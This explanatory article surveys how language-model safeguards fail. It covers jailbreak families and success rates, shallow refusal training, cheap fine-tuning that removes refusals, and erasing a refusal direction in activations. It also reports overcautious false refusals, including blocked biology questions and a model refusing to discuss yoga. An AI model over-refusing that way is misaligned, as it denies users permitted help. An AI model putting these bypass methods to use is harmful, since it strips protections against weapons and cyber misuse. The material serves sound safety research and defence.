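# Jailbreaks and the removal of safety training from language models: how the methods and the defences compare

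## What are a language model's safeguards, and how do people get past them?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models can help with almost anything people write about, including some things their developers don't want them to help with. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some safeguards into the model and place others around it.

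Someone who wants harmful help from a model can get past its safeguards in two main ways. They can jailbreak the model, which means wording the request so that the safeguards fail, without changing the model itself. Or they can tamper with the model, which means altering it until it stops refusing. Which methods they can use, and which safeguards they face, depends mostly on how much access they have to the model. For example, they may have only a chat window, or they may have a full copy of the model on a hard drive.

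### How a model is made

A model contains layers of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on those in the next layer. Training adjusts these weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of it. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct the model's mistakes. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has no particular tendency to answer or refuse questions.

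In the second stage, the developer trains the base model on demonstrations of good answers and then on people's ratings, to make the kinds of answers that raters liked more likely. This stage teaches the model to follow instructions and, through refusal training, to decline harmful requests. Much of this work is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Anyone else who can fine-tune the model can use the same procedure to teach it something different.

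Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, before refusal training, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Refusal training mainly changes how the model responds to requests, and has much less effect on what it is able to say. So a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well still have the relevant knowledge of chemistry.

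Using the model doesn't change its weights. As the prompt passes through the layers, each layer computes numbers called activations. Some safeguards check the activations for signs of a harmful request, and some forms of tampering change the activations while the model runs.

### The layers of protection on a closed model

A closed model is one that users reach only through its developer's service, so every request passes through systems the developer controls. Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring as safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. A classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of the text. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a prompt or answer, the request goes to a less capable Claude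 model. Offline monitoring looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it keeps customer data for 30 days in order to study jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has hurt it with customers.

Access controls determine who can use which version of a model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5.

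Most services also use system instructions, which are text that the developer, or a business building on the model, puts before the user's message. They are attractive because they are quick to change. But the model receives them as more text, and whether it follows them when a user tries to override them again depends on its training.

One layer of safeguards can use information from another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to refuse more readily when the service has flagged a user as a possible high risk. The card also gives results for jailbreaks against the model alone, but warns that these test only one layer, because the classifiers in the released product make a jailbreak much harder. Safeguards also cause false refusals, in which they block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that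 the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model wholly resistant to jailbreaks, so it stacks layers of safeguards. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the pair should miss just 1%, but only if their misses are independent. Testing each layer alone therefore doesn't measure how well the stack works. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined whether safeguards fail independently, using a stack of seven. When the same attack was run twice on the undefended model, largely the same harmful requests got through (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match), and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation than that. The safeguards did tend to fail on the same requests, but largely because some requests are easier to get answered whichever safeguard is in place. Difficulty accounted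 for 71% or 83% of the overlap, depending on the statistical method. A bigger problem for stacking is that four of the seven safeguards returned the undefended model's own response to nearly every adversarial prompt.

### What remains once the weights are public

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, so most of the safeguards described above no longer apply. The developer can publish filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable, since the user can choose not to run them. The user also writes the system instructions, and the developer has no user account to monitor or close.

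Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take copies down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, though a determined one can find a copy elsewhere.

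Once a model's weights are released, the only safeguards that remain are those built into the weights. These are the refusal training, any gaps in knowledge that the developer created by filtering the pretraining data, and any further training meant to make these survive tampering. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious. The same would apply to a closed model if somebody stole its weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

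### Two routes and the access they need

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines a jailbreak formally. Let M be the model and P a harmful prompt that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to P and sends M the result, T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the response, M(T(P)), fulfils the intent of P. The judge also sees the original P, because T(P) may disguise that intent. In the same notation, tampering can leave P unchanged and replace M with an altered model M′. An attacker can also combine the two methods by sending T(P) to M′.

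Most jailbreaks need very little access to the model. Only six of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues tabulate require its internals. The rest work by sending prompts, and many of them revise the prompts based on the model's answers, often using another language model to write them. A programming interface, which lets a customer's software send the requests, makes this trial and error fast and cheap.

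Tampering requires some ability to change the model. Someone who downloads the weights can change them freely. A fine-tuning service gives customers a more limited ability. The developer trains a version of a closed model on examples the customer supplies, but keeps the weights.

| Access | Attacks available | Defences available |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, through a website or app | Jailbreaks over one message or many, written by hand or by another model | Refusal training, system instructions, filters on prompts and answers, account monitoring, withdrawal of the model |
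| Programming interface | The same, plus automated search over large numbers of prompts | The same, though the customer often writes part of the system instructions |
| Fine-tuning service | All of the above, plus tampering by way of the training examples | All of the above, plus screening of the examples, safety data mixed into the training, and tests or repairs afterwards |
| Full weights | All of the above, plus prompts computed from the model's internals, fine-tuning without oversight, and direct changes to weights or activations | Only what is in the weights: refusal training, gaps left by data filtering, training for tamper resistance |

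The big drop in the right-hand column is between the last two rows. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for tampering, sorts defences by the stage at which they act. Those that act during or after fine-tuning require a provider who controls the process, so only defences built in before release remain for downloaded weights. Publishing weights is irreversible, so Casper and colleagues suggest that developers first experiment with partial access and watch for unexpected uses.

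Access in one row can also help an attacker in another. Bengio and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to find weaknesses in a closed model by studying a similar open-weight one. This would give the attacker some of the benefit of full access, even if the target offers only a chat window.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection a third party attacks the user. The third party plants instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as a browser) reads and follows them while doing its job, perhaps by sending the user's private files to a stranger. One defence against prompt injection is to ask the user to confirm a payment before it goes through, which the user will probably not mind because they also want to stop the attack. This doesn't work against a jailbreaker,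 who would approve the payment.

Sources use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI calls a prompt injection "direct" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" when the attack comes through third-party content. In their survey of attacks on agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate how an attack reaches the agent from what it aims to achieve. They count planted text as a jailbreak if it gets the agent past an explicit safety policy, but not if it only diverts the agent from an authorised task.

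A model's resistance to indirect injection is weak evidence about its resistance to misuse by its own user, and vice versa. Gray Swan, a company that does red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), ran 1,810 indirect injection attacks on GPT-6 Astra. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the test did not measure how well Astra resists a user who wants help with a weapon.

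### The misuse that developers fear most

The heavier safeguards mainly address biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. One study found that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It is less clear how much this skill would help an attacker make a weapon, since they would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical competence. Anthropic's more recent assessments of Fable 5 are less tentative and show that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities not available elsewhere. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Under expert supervision but without hints, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser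 and built a working attack in 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections. It needed another 12 hours for the official release.

A weapons project usually requires more than one correct answer. Suppose an attacker needs correct help with ten steps, and a jailbreak yields it 80% of the time, independently at each step. The chance of getting correct help with all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Asking again mainly helps people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they needed the model less to begin with. Each further question also gives the monitoring another chance to detect the account.

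Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks rates them by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks they work on, how little effort they take to use and how easy they are to find. By these criteria, the worst kind is a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies set the threshold differently. A jailbreak's rating also depends on what other tools can do at the time. One that got a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have rated as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

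The US government set a different threshold in June 2026, when it imposed export controls after Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone from June 12 until July 1. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that weaker models, its own and other companies', could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is sensible to ask for a comparison with other models.

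Its own scale, however, lets one output raise the rating by itself if it is dangerous enough, for instance a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in very widely used software. So in computer security a single answer may sometimes be enough. A biological equivalent is harder to think of, because someone still has to do the laboratory work.

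## Why can a prompt defeat safety training?

A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so what the model learned in refusal training is still there. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why that training can fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model picks up abilities from a wide range of text, but refusal training covers much less, so the model can understand and answer some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse.

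Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. This helps explain why so many different tricks work, since a prompt often only has to get the model past those words.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot to correct mistakes when asked, but never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. These become competing objectives when a reader pastes in a plot summary that names the wrong murderer and asks for corrections, because the chatbot can't correct the summary without revealing the ending. Mismatched generalisation can occur if all the publisher's training examples were in English and a reader asks about the ending in Welsh. The chatbot understands the question because it learned Welsh in pretraining, but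 it wasn't trained to keep the secret in Welsh and might answer.

To test the two ideas, Wei and colleagues built jailbreaks based on each and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' own red-teaming. One jailbreak required the answer to begin with words that rarely come before a refusal. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the opening was a plain greeting. Another set style rules that excluded the usual phrases of a refusal. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. The samples are small (22% of 32 is seven requests), but both comparisons suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just how unusual they were.

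To exploit mismatched generalisation, they encoded the requests in a form that had probably appeared in the models' pretraining data but not in their refusal training. This worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. It hardly ever worked on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was safer than the more capable models in this respect because it usually couldn't decode the request.

Combinations of tricks did much better, and the best one succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4. An attacker who tried all 28 jailbreaks on each request would have got an answer every time from both models. The researchers counted any answer that was on topic, whether or not it was correct. Training against one kind of jailbreak didn't help much with the rest. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other methods still worked on it. Under the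 role-play attacks, it also refused a harmless request.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. The conflict between objectives is part of the training. In the method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, even the stage that teaches refusal penalises the model for drifting too far from the base model. More capability could make mismatched generalisation worse, since refusal training has to cover every new language or code the model learns. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter can't flag an encoded request, for example, unless it can read it.

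The evidence for the two causes is indirect, because the researchers couldn't see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure as not well enough understood. The causes also overlap in practice, as the successful combinations show.

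### The first few words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To find out where in an answer refusal training has its effect, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and fed them to two versions of the same model: the base model and the version with refusal training. At each position in the answer, both versions give a probability to every possible next token. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

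D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability the refusal-trained model gives token v, q(v) is the probability the base model gives it, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the two models agree exactly, D is zero. If the trained model gives a refusal token a 99% chance, the base model gives it 10%, and all other tokens are counted as one, D is about 2.2.

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence between the safety-trained model and its base model was far higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is past those tokens, the trained model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

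A small change to the start of its answers can make a model look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. Forcing its answers to begin with an apology and a refusal cut the figure to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining that people who start by refusing don't usually go on to help, so refusal training can take the shortcut of just making such openings more likely. The chat version of Llama-2-7B did begin 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

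The probability of a particular harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, while the second stays close to one. Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example answers don't start helping with a bomb and then change their minds, so the examples don't show the model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, nearly all answers to harmful requests soon begin with a refusal, so training rarely penalises what would have followed a different opening.

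*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mathematical explanation. Training changes the weights most where the model predicts badly. After the first words of a refusal, the base model can already predict the rest quite well, so training on those later words changes the weights little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the weakness of safety training to a training signal that concentrates on early tokens and decays. Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the model's later predictions are almost certain. The average probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose but well short of that assumption, so the proof describes an idealised version of the effect.

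Shallow safety training explains why jailbreaks concentrate on the opening of the model's answer. Some interfaces let the user write this opening. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama-2-7B continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and when given 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. An attacker without this access can look for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening likely, or turn up the model's randomness and ask many times until one appears by chance. The finding also connects to competing objectives, because after an agreeable opening, the model's tendency to continue text plausibly works against a refusal.

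The same weakness makes fine-tuning dangerous, because a few updates to the weights can undo safety training that affects only a few tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer.

### Making refusals deeper

Qi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on the missing examples, answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. They used 256 harmful requests and, in half of the cases, put 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also mixed in harmless requests to keep the model useful.

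| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a string to add to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied randomness | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The defence helped most against the attack that most resembles the training examples, and much less against automated search. Qi and colleagues also warned that new attacks adapted to the defence might defeat it.

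The second remedy is for companies that fine-tune models for customers. It limits how far the early tokens can move. In ordinary fine-tuning, each token in an example pulls the weights towards making that token more likely. The modified version multiplies the pull of the token at position t by

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the logarithm of the token's probability under the original model minus its logarithm under the model in training. At the start the two models are the same, so Δ is 0 and w is 1. As the token becomes more likely than it originally was, Δ turns negative and the pull weakens, and a larger β makes it weaken sooner. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once its probability has risen tenfold, a token at positions two to five has only about 2% of its normal pull, while a later token still has 89%.

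With this limit, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. The model could still learn most of what an honest customer would want. It scored 98.5% on writing database queries, against 99.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, but lost more on school mathematics (37.4% against 41.7%). Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can leave the limit out.

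Later studies have extended refusals further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, and between tokens 20 and 100 they suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as with a standard method. In *SafeThinker* (2026), an earlier defence that relied on refusal words at the start of the answer failed more than 80% of the time on a Llama 3 model once the attacker supplied 20 harmful tokens. The paper's new defence kept attack success below 6% at every length tested.

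A defender could also exploit the shortcut by forcing every answer to start with a refusal, which *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tests as a comparison. On a Llama 3.1 model, this method produced safe responses to 99.0% of the requests in one harmful set, but it also raised the refusal rate on a harmless set from 10% to 29%. The opening strongly affects the rest of the answer for both harmful and harmless requests.

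But depth may not be quite the right goal. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful phrase at a random point in a refusal and had the model continue from there. The continuation could be harmful even after a long stretch of refusal. They argue that a model must be able to recover at any point in its answer, and they trained one to recover from the most damaging of several random insertions. The training helped against insertion and did about as well as other methods against several common jailbreaks.

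It is also unclear whether a model still detects that a request is harmful once it starts to comply. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trained an activation probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones before the answer began. When the model was forced to begin its answer agreeably, the probe's accuracy fell almost to chance. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer, and found that the activations there separated harmful from harmless more clearly the further into the answer the marker was placed. These results are compatible, because a probe trained at the start may fail later if the information has moved. The second study suggests that the model still has the information but doesn't use it while writing.

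### The families of jailbreak

Most jailbreaks belong to one of a few families, and many combine several.

- **Framing and role-play** present the request as fiction, research or part of some ordinary task, or give the model a character to play. They mainly exploit competing objectives, since the model has learned to follow instructions and stay in a part.
- **Disguised or encoded text** hides the request in a code, another language, a piece of software or scattered fragments. This is the clearest use of mismatched generalisation.
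- **Gradual escalation** begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over many turns. Xu and colleagues attribute its success to safety data that consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges, which is again mismatched generalisation. The habit of continuing consistently probably helps too.
- **Long runs of examples** fill the prompt with exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests of the kind it should refuse. The model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt then competes with its training to refuse, and the prompt may be much longer than anything in that training.
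- **Automated search** uses a program to vary the prompt and keep what works. Some programs work on individual tokens and try to bring about an agreeable opening, which takes advantage of shallow training. Others have a second language model rewrite the request, and can find weaknesses of either kind.

Xu and colleagues ran 13 jailbreaks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives the attack success rates for some of them.

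| Type of jailbreak | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | o1-mini (2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Qwen3-235B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an agreeable opening | 95% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Variations on stock prompts | 92.5% | 9% | 1% | 56% |
| Persuasive framing | 62.5% | 10% | 15% | 66% |
| Request rewritten and hidden in another task | 83% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 81% |
| Other languages | 68.5% | 2% | 17% | 28% |
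| Encoded text | 9.5% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Escalation over several turns | 70% | 53% | 35.5% | 64.5% |

Stock prompts, searches for an agreeable opening and plain translation have become less effective on some newer models. Hiding the request in another task still works on all four models, and escalation over several turns remains fairly effective. Both methods are harder to recognise from the wording of any single message. But the developer's training seems to matter more than the release date. Qwen3-235B came out after o1-mini, and its average attack success rate was 61.8%, slightly higher than that of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

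The results for encoded text partly support the 2023 prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, as expected if models that are better at reading codes can be attacked in more ways. But o1-mini, which is also much more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, resisted nearly every attempt. A model must be capable enough to read the encoded text for this attack to work, but refusal training can apparently prevent it.

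Xu and colleagues didn't test attacks that use long runs of examples, so how those have fared is harder to say. Mia and colleagues found that an attack based on examples succeeded only 2% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model, and that a token-level search never succeeded. On the same model, a search that used another language model to rewrite the prompt succeeded 40% of the time, and an attack that disguised requests as code succeeded 62% of the time. They concluded in 2026 that newer models resist plain harmful requests better, but that this doesn't make them robust to jailbreaks. Outside testers' findings on the latest systems fit that conclusion.

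### What visible reasoning changes

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In principle this should help with both causes and with shallow training, because the model can work out what a disguised request means, and whether to refuse it, before writing the first word of the answer. Xu and colleagues think this partly explains the low rates for o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules. They also credit red-teaming and layered safety training, and their comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the reasoning.

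Refusals don't normally depend on reasoning. When *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) disabled the neurons most important for a model's reasoning, its reasoning got much worse but its refusals hardly changed. So a model may be able to work out that a disguised request is harmful and still not apply its training to refuse. The study's remedy is to train models to explain their refusals step by step.

Safety training has so far worked better on open requests than on hidden ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long text, so the model had to put them together. Two methods of safety training for reasoning models brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 100% safe responses when the text stated the request outright, but both were less reliable when the model had to infer it. False refusals on a separate set of harmless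 prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other. That is a very large increase in false refusals for incomplete protection, though results from a model this small may not show what a larger one could learn.

A model's reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Mia and colleagues describe a jailbreak that draws the model into long, harmless reasoning, which weakens its tendency to refuse what follows. In their own tests on an agent, another attack raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%. Only 12% of the final answers were harmful, so checking the final answer may be too late for an agent that acts on its plans.

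*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation and commit to a safety decision in a separate step before it replies. This spread the effect of training across the assessment instead of concentrating it in the first words of the answer. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so the decision influences what the model writes. An attacker who can mislead the assessment therefore has a good chance of getting the answer.

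## Why does a little further training undo safety training?

Refusal training leaves a model's abilities largely in place, so very little has to change for the model to use them on harmful requests. In 2023 several groups of researchers found that fine-tuning on 10 to 100 harmful examples was enough to make a model rarely refuse at all, and that ordinary, harmless fine-tuning also made models refuse less often. Fine-tuning has this effect by changing the model's weights, whereas a jailbreak leaves them unchanged and has to get past the refusal training again with every request.

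### The 2023 results

In 2023 OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta released the weights of Llama 2. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether both models would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. They collected 330 such requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, counting only those that scored 5 as harmful.

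Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of test requests it answered harmfully from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, and to 80.3% with fifty. None of the test requests appeared in the training examples, so the models had become more willing to help with harmful requests in general.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) got similar results on eight open-weight models from five organisations, using 100 examples and one hour on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models). They checked refusals on three kinds of harmful request that the examples didn't cover. The examples were all single exchanges in English, but the training also made the models comply with harmful requests in French and Chinese, and in conversations of several turns.

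Larger models were no harder to change. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned a model with 70 billion weights that was the most capable open-weight model at its release. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes little computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned one refused five. The whole project cost less than $200. The model scored 62% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before fine-tuning and 63% after.

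Removing a model's safety training soon took even less computing time. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), it took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For Llama 3 70B, a standard method took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The result can be a small file that anyone with a copy of the model can add to it, so one person can do this work for many others.

Newer models have the same weakness. In early 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, and that R1's answers stayed as good as before. All 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench* were vulnerable to at least one form of tampering that left their abilities largely intact.

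There is less public evidence about the very largest models. CTC West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from a counterterrorism research centre, reports that someone has removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion. When the article appeared, nobody outside the company that made K3 could say whether its refusals would be harder to remove.

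### Harmless data can weaken refusals too

A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to tutor school students may weaken its refusals without meaning to, and may not check whether it has. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning their two models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and helpful answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A second harmless collection had a slightly smaller effect. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where refusals weakened most.

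Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much larger effect in newer models. They used the 2023 test requests with a different judge, and compared LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight. All the training data came from Alpaca.

| Model and method | Harmful answers before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
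| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The most dramatic figure probably overstates the risk to a careful customer. Llama's MMLU score fell from 69% to 55% after the same 100 examples, and a company would probably notice a loss that large and start again. But Qwen's score fell only from 74% to 70%, and its refusals still collapsed. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Experiments in a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also found that harmless examples can weaken refusals, but that the effects of tampering vary a lot between models. So harmless data does erode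 safety training, but how much depends heavily on the model and how it is trained. Deliberate training on harmful examples erodes it much more reliably.

Removing the most damaging examples from the harmless data would reduce the problem somewhat, but most of it would remain. Guo and colleagues ranked the examples by how strongly each one pulled the weights in the same direction as harmful training would. Training on the 100 examples with the weakest pull still brought the share of harmful answers to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100.

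### Why so little has to change

Ten examples can't teach a model chemistry or computer security, so a model that answers competently after training on them must already have had the knowledge. It must also have had the general skill of answering questions, which developers train into chat models to make them useful. The examples only have to make the model apply that skill to requests it used to refuse.

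This also explains why the change spreads to topics that the examples don't cover. Lermen and colleagues' model stopped refusing most requests involving copyright, although its training data didn't include any. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the examples. A model could in principle learn each answer separately, but in every example the model answers a request it would have refused, so a general shift away from refusing makes all the answers more likely at once. Shallow safety training makes this shift even easier, because much of the shift only has to affect the first few words.

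Guo and colleagues looked for signs of this inside Llama-3.1-8B. They first gave the model extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals, which brought its rate of harmful answers down to 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 59.6%. They also measured, layer by layer, how strongly the model leaned towards refusing or complying at the first word of its answer. After the harmless training, the tendency to refuse still grew from layer to layer, but the tendency to comply grew more and ended up stronger.

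To check which part of the model was responsible, the researchers took the final layer's activations from the model before the harmless training and put them into the weakened model. This restored 96.9% of the lean towards refusal that the weakened model had lost. Putting the weakened model's activations into the original made it lean towards compliance. The weakened model therefore still had most of the machinery for refusing, and the harmless training had mainly damaged how that machinery's output affected the answer.

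The damage was also easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Even without more training, starting the model's answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. These repairs help a company that has weakened its own model by accident, but they don't stop someone who removed the refusals on purpose. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

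*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations that researchers have proposed. Safety may depend on a small share of the weights. A model may also be "elastic", springing back towards what it learned in pretraining because pretraining used far more data than safety training. Or safe behaviour may occupy a limited region of possible weight settings, and training for another purpose could push a model out of it. These explanations are compatible, and all predict that small changes can do a lot of damage.

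LoRA works for the same reason. Imagine one layer's weights as a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which holds a million numbers. LoRA learns two narrow tables, for example 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000, and multiplies them together to get a correction for the full table. The two narrow tables hold only 8,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original million. A correction built this way can shift the layer's behaviour in only a few independent ways. This would seriously limit an attempt to teach a model a new science, but a general shift away from refusing needs few changes.

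The same limit explains why LoRA did so little accidental harm with 100 harmless examples. Training on harmful examples directs LoRA's few adjustments at refusals, while training on harmless ones has no particular tendency to do so. With 5,000 harmless examples, the accidental changes had more time to build up.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that refusal depends on something simple. At each point in a text, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, often thousands long, which one can treat as a position in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers have found that some directions in this space correspond to concepts, such as a language or a sentiment. The further the activations extend along one of these directions, the more strongly the concept is present.

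Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separated harmful requests from harmless ones in each of 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. To test whether this direction caused refusals, they erased it, and models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one model refused to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

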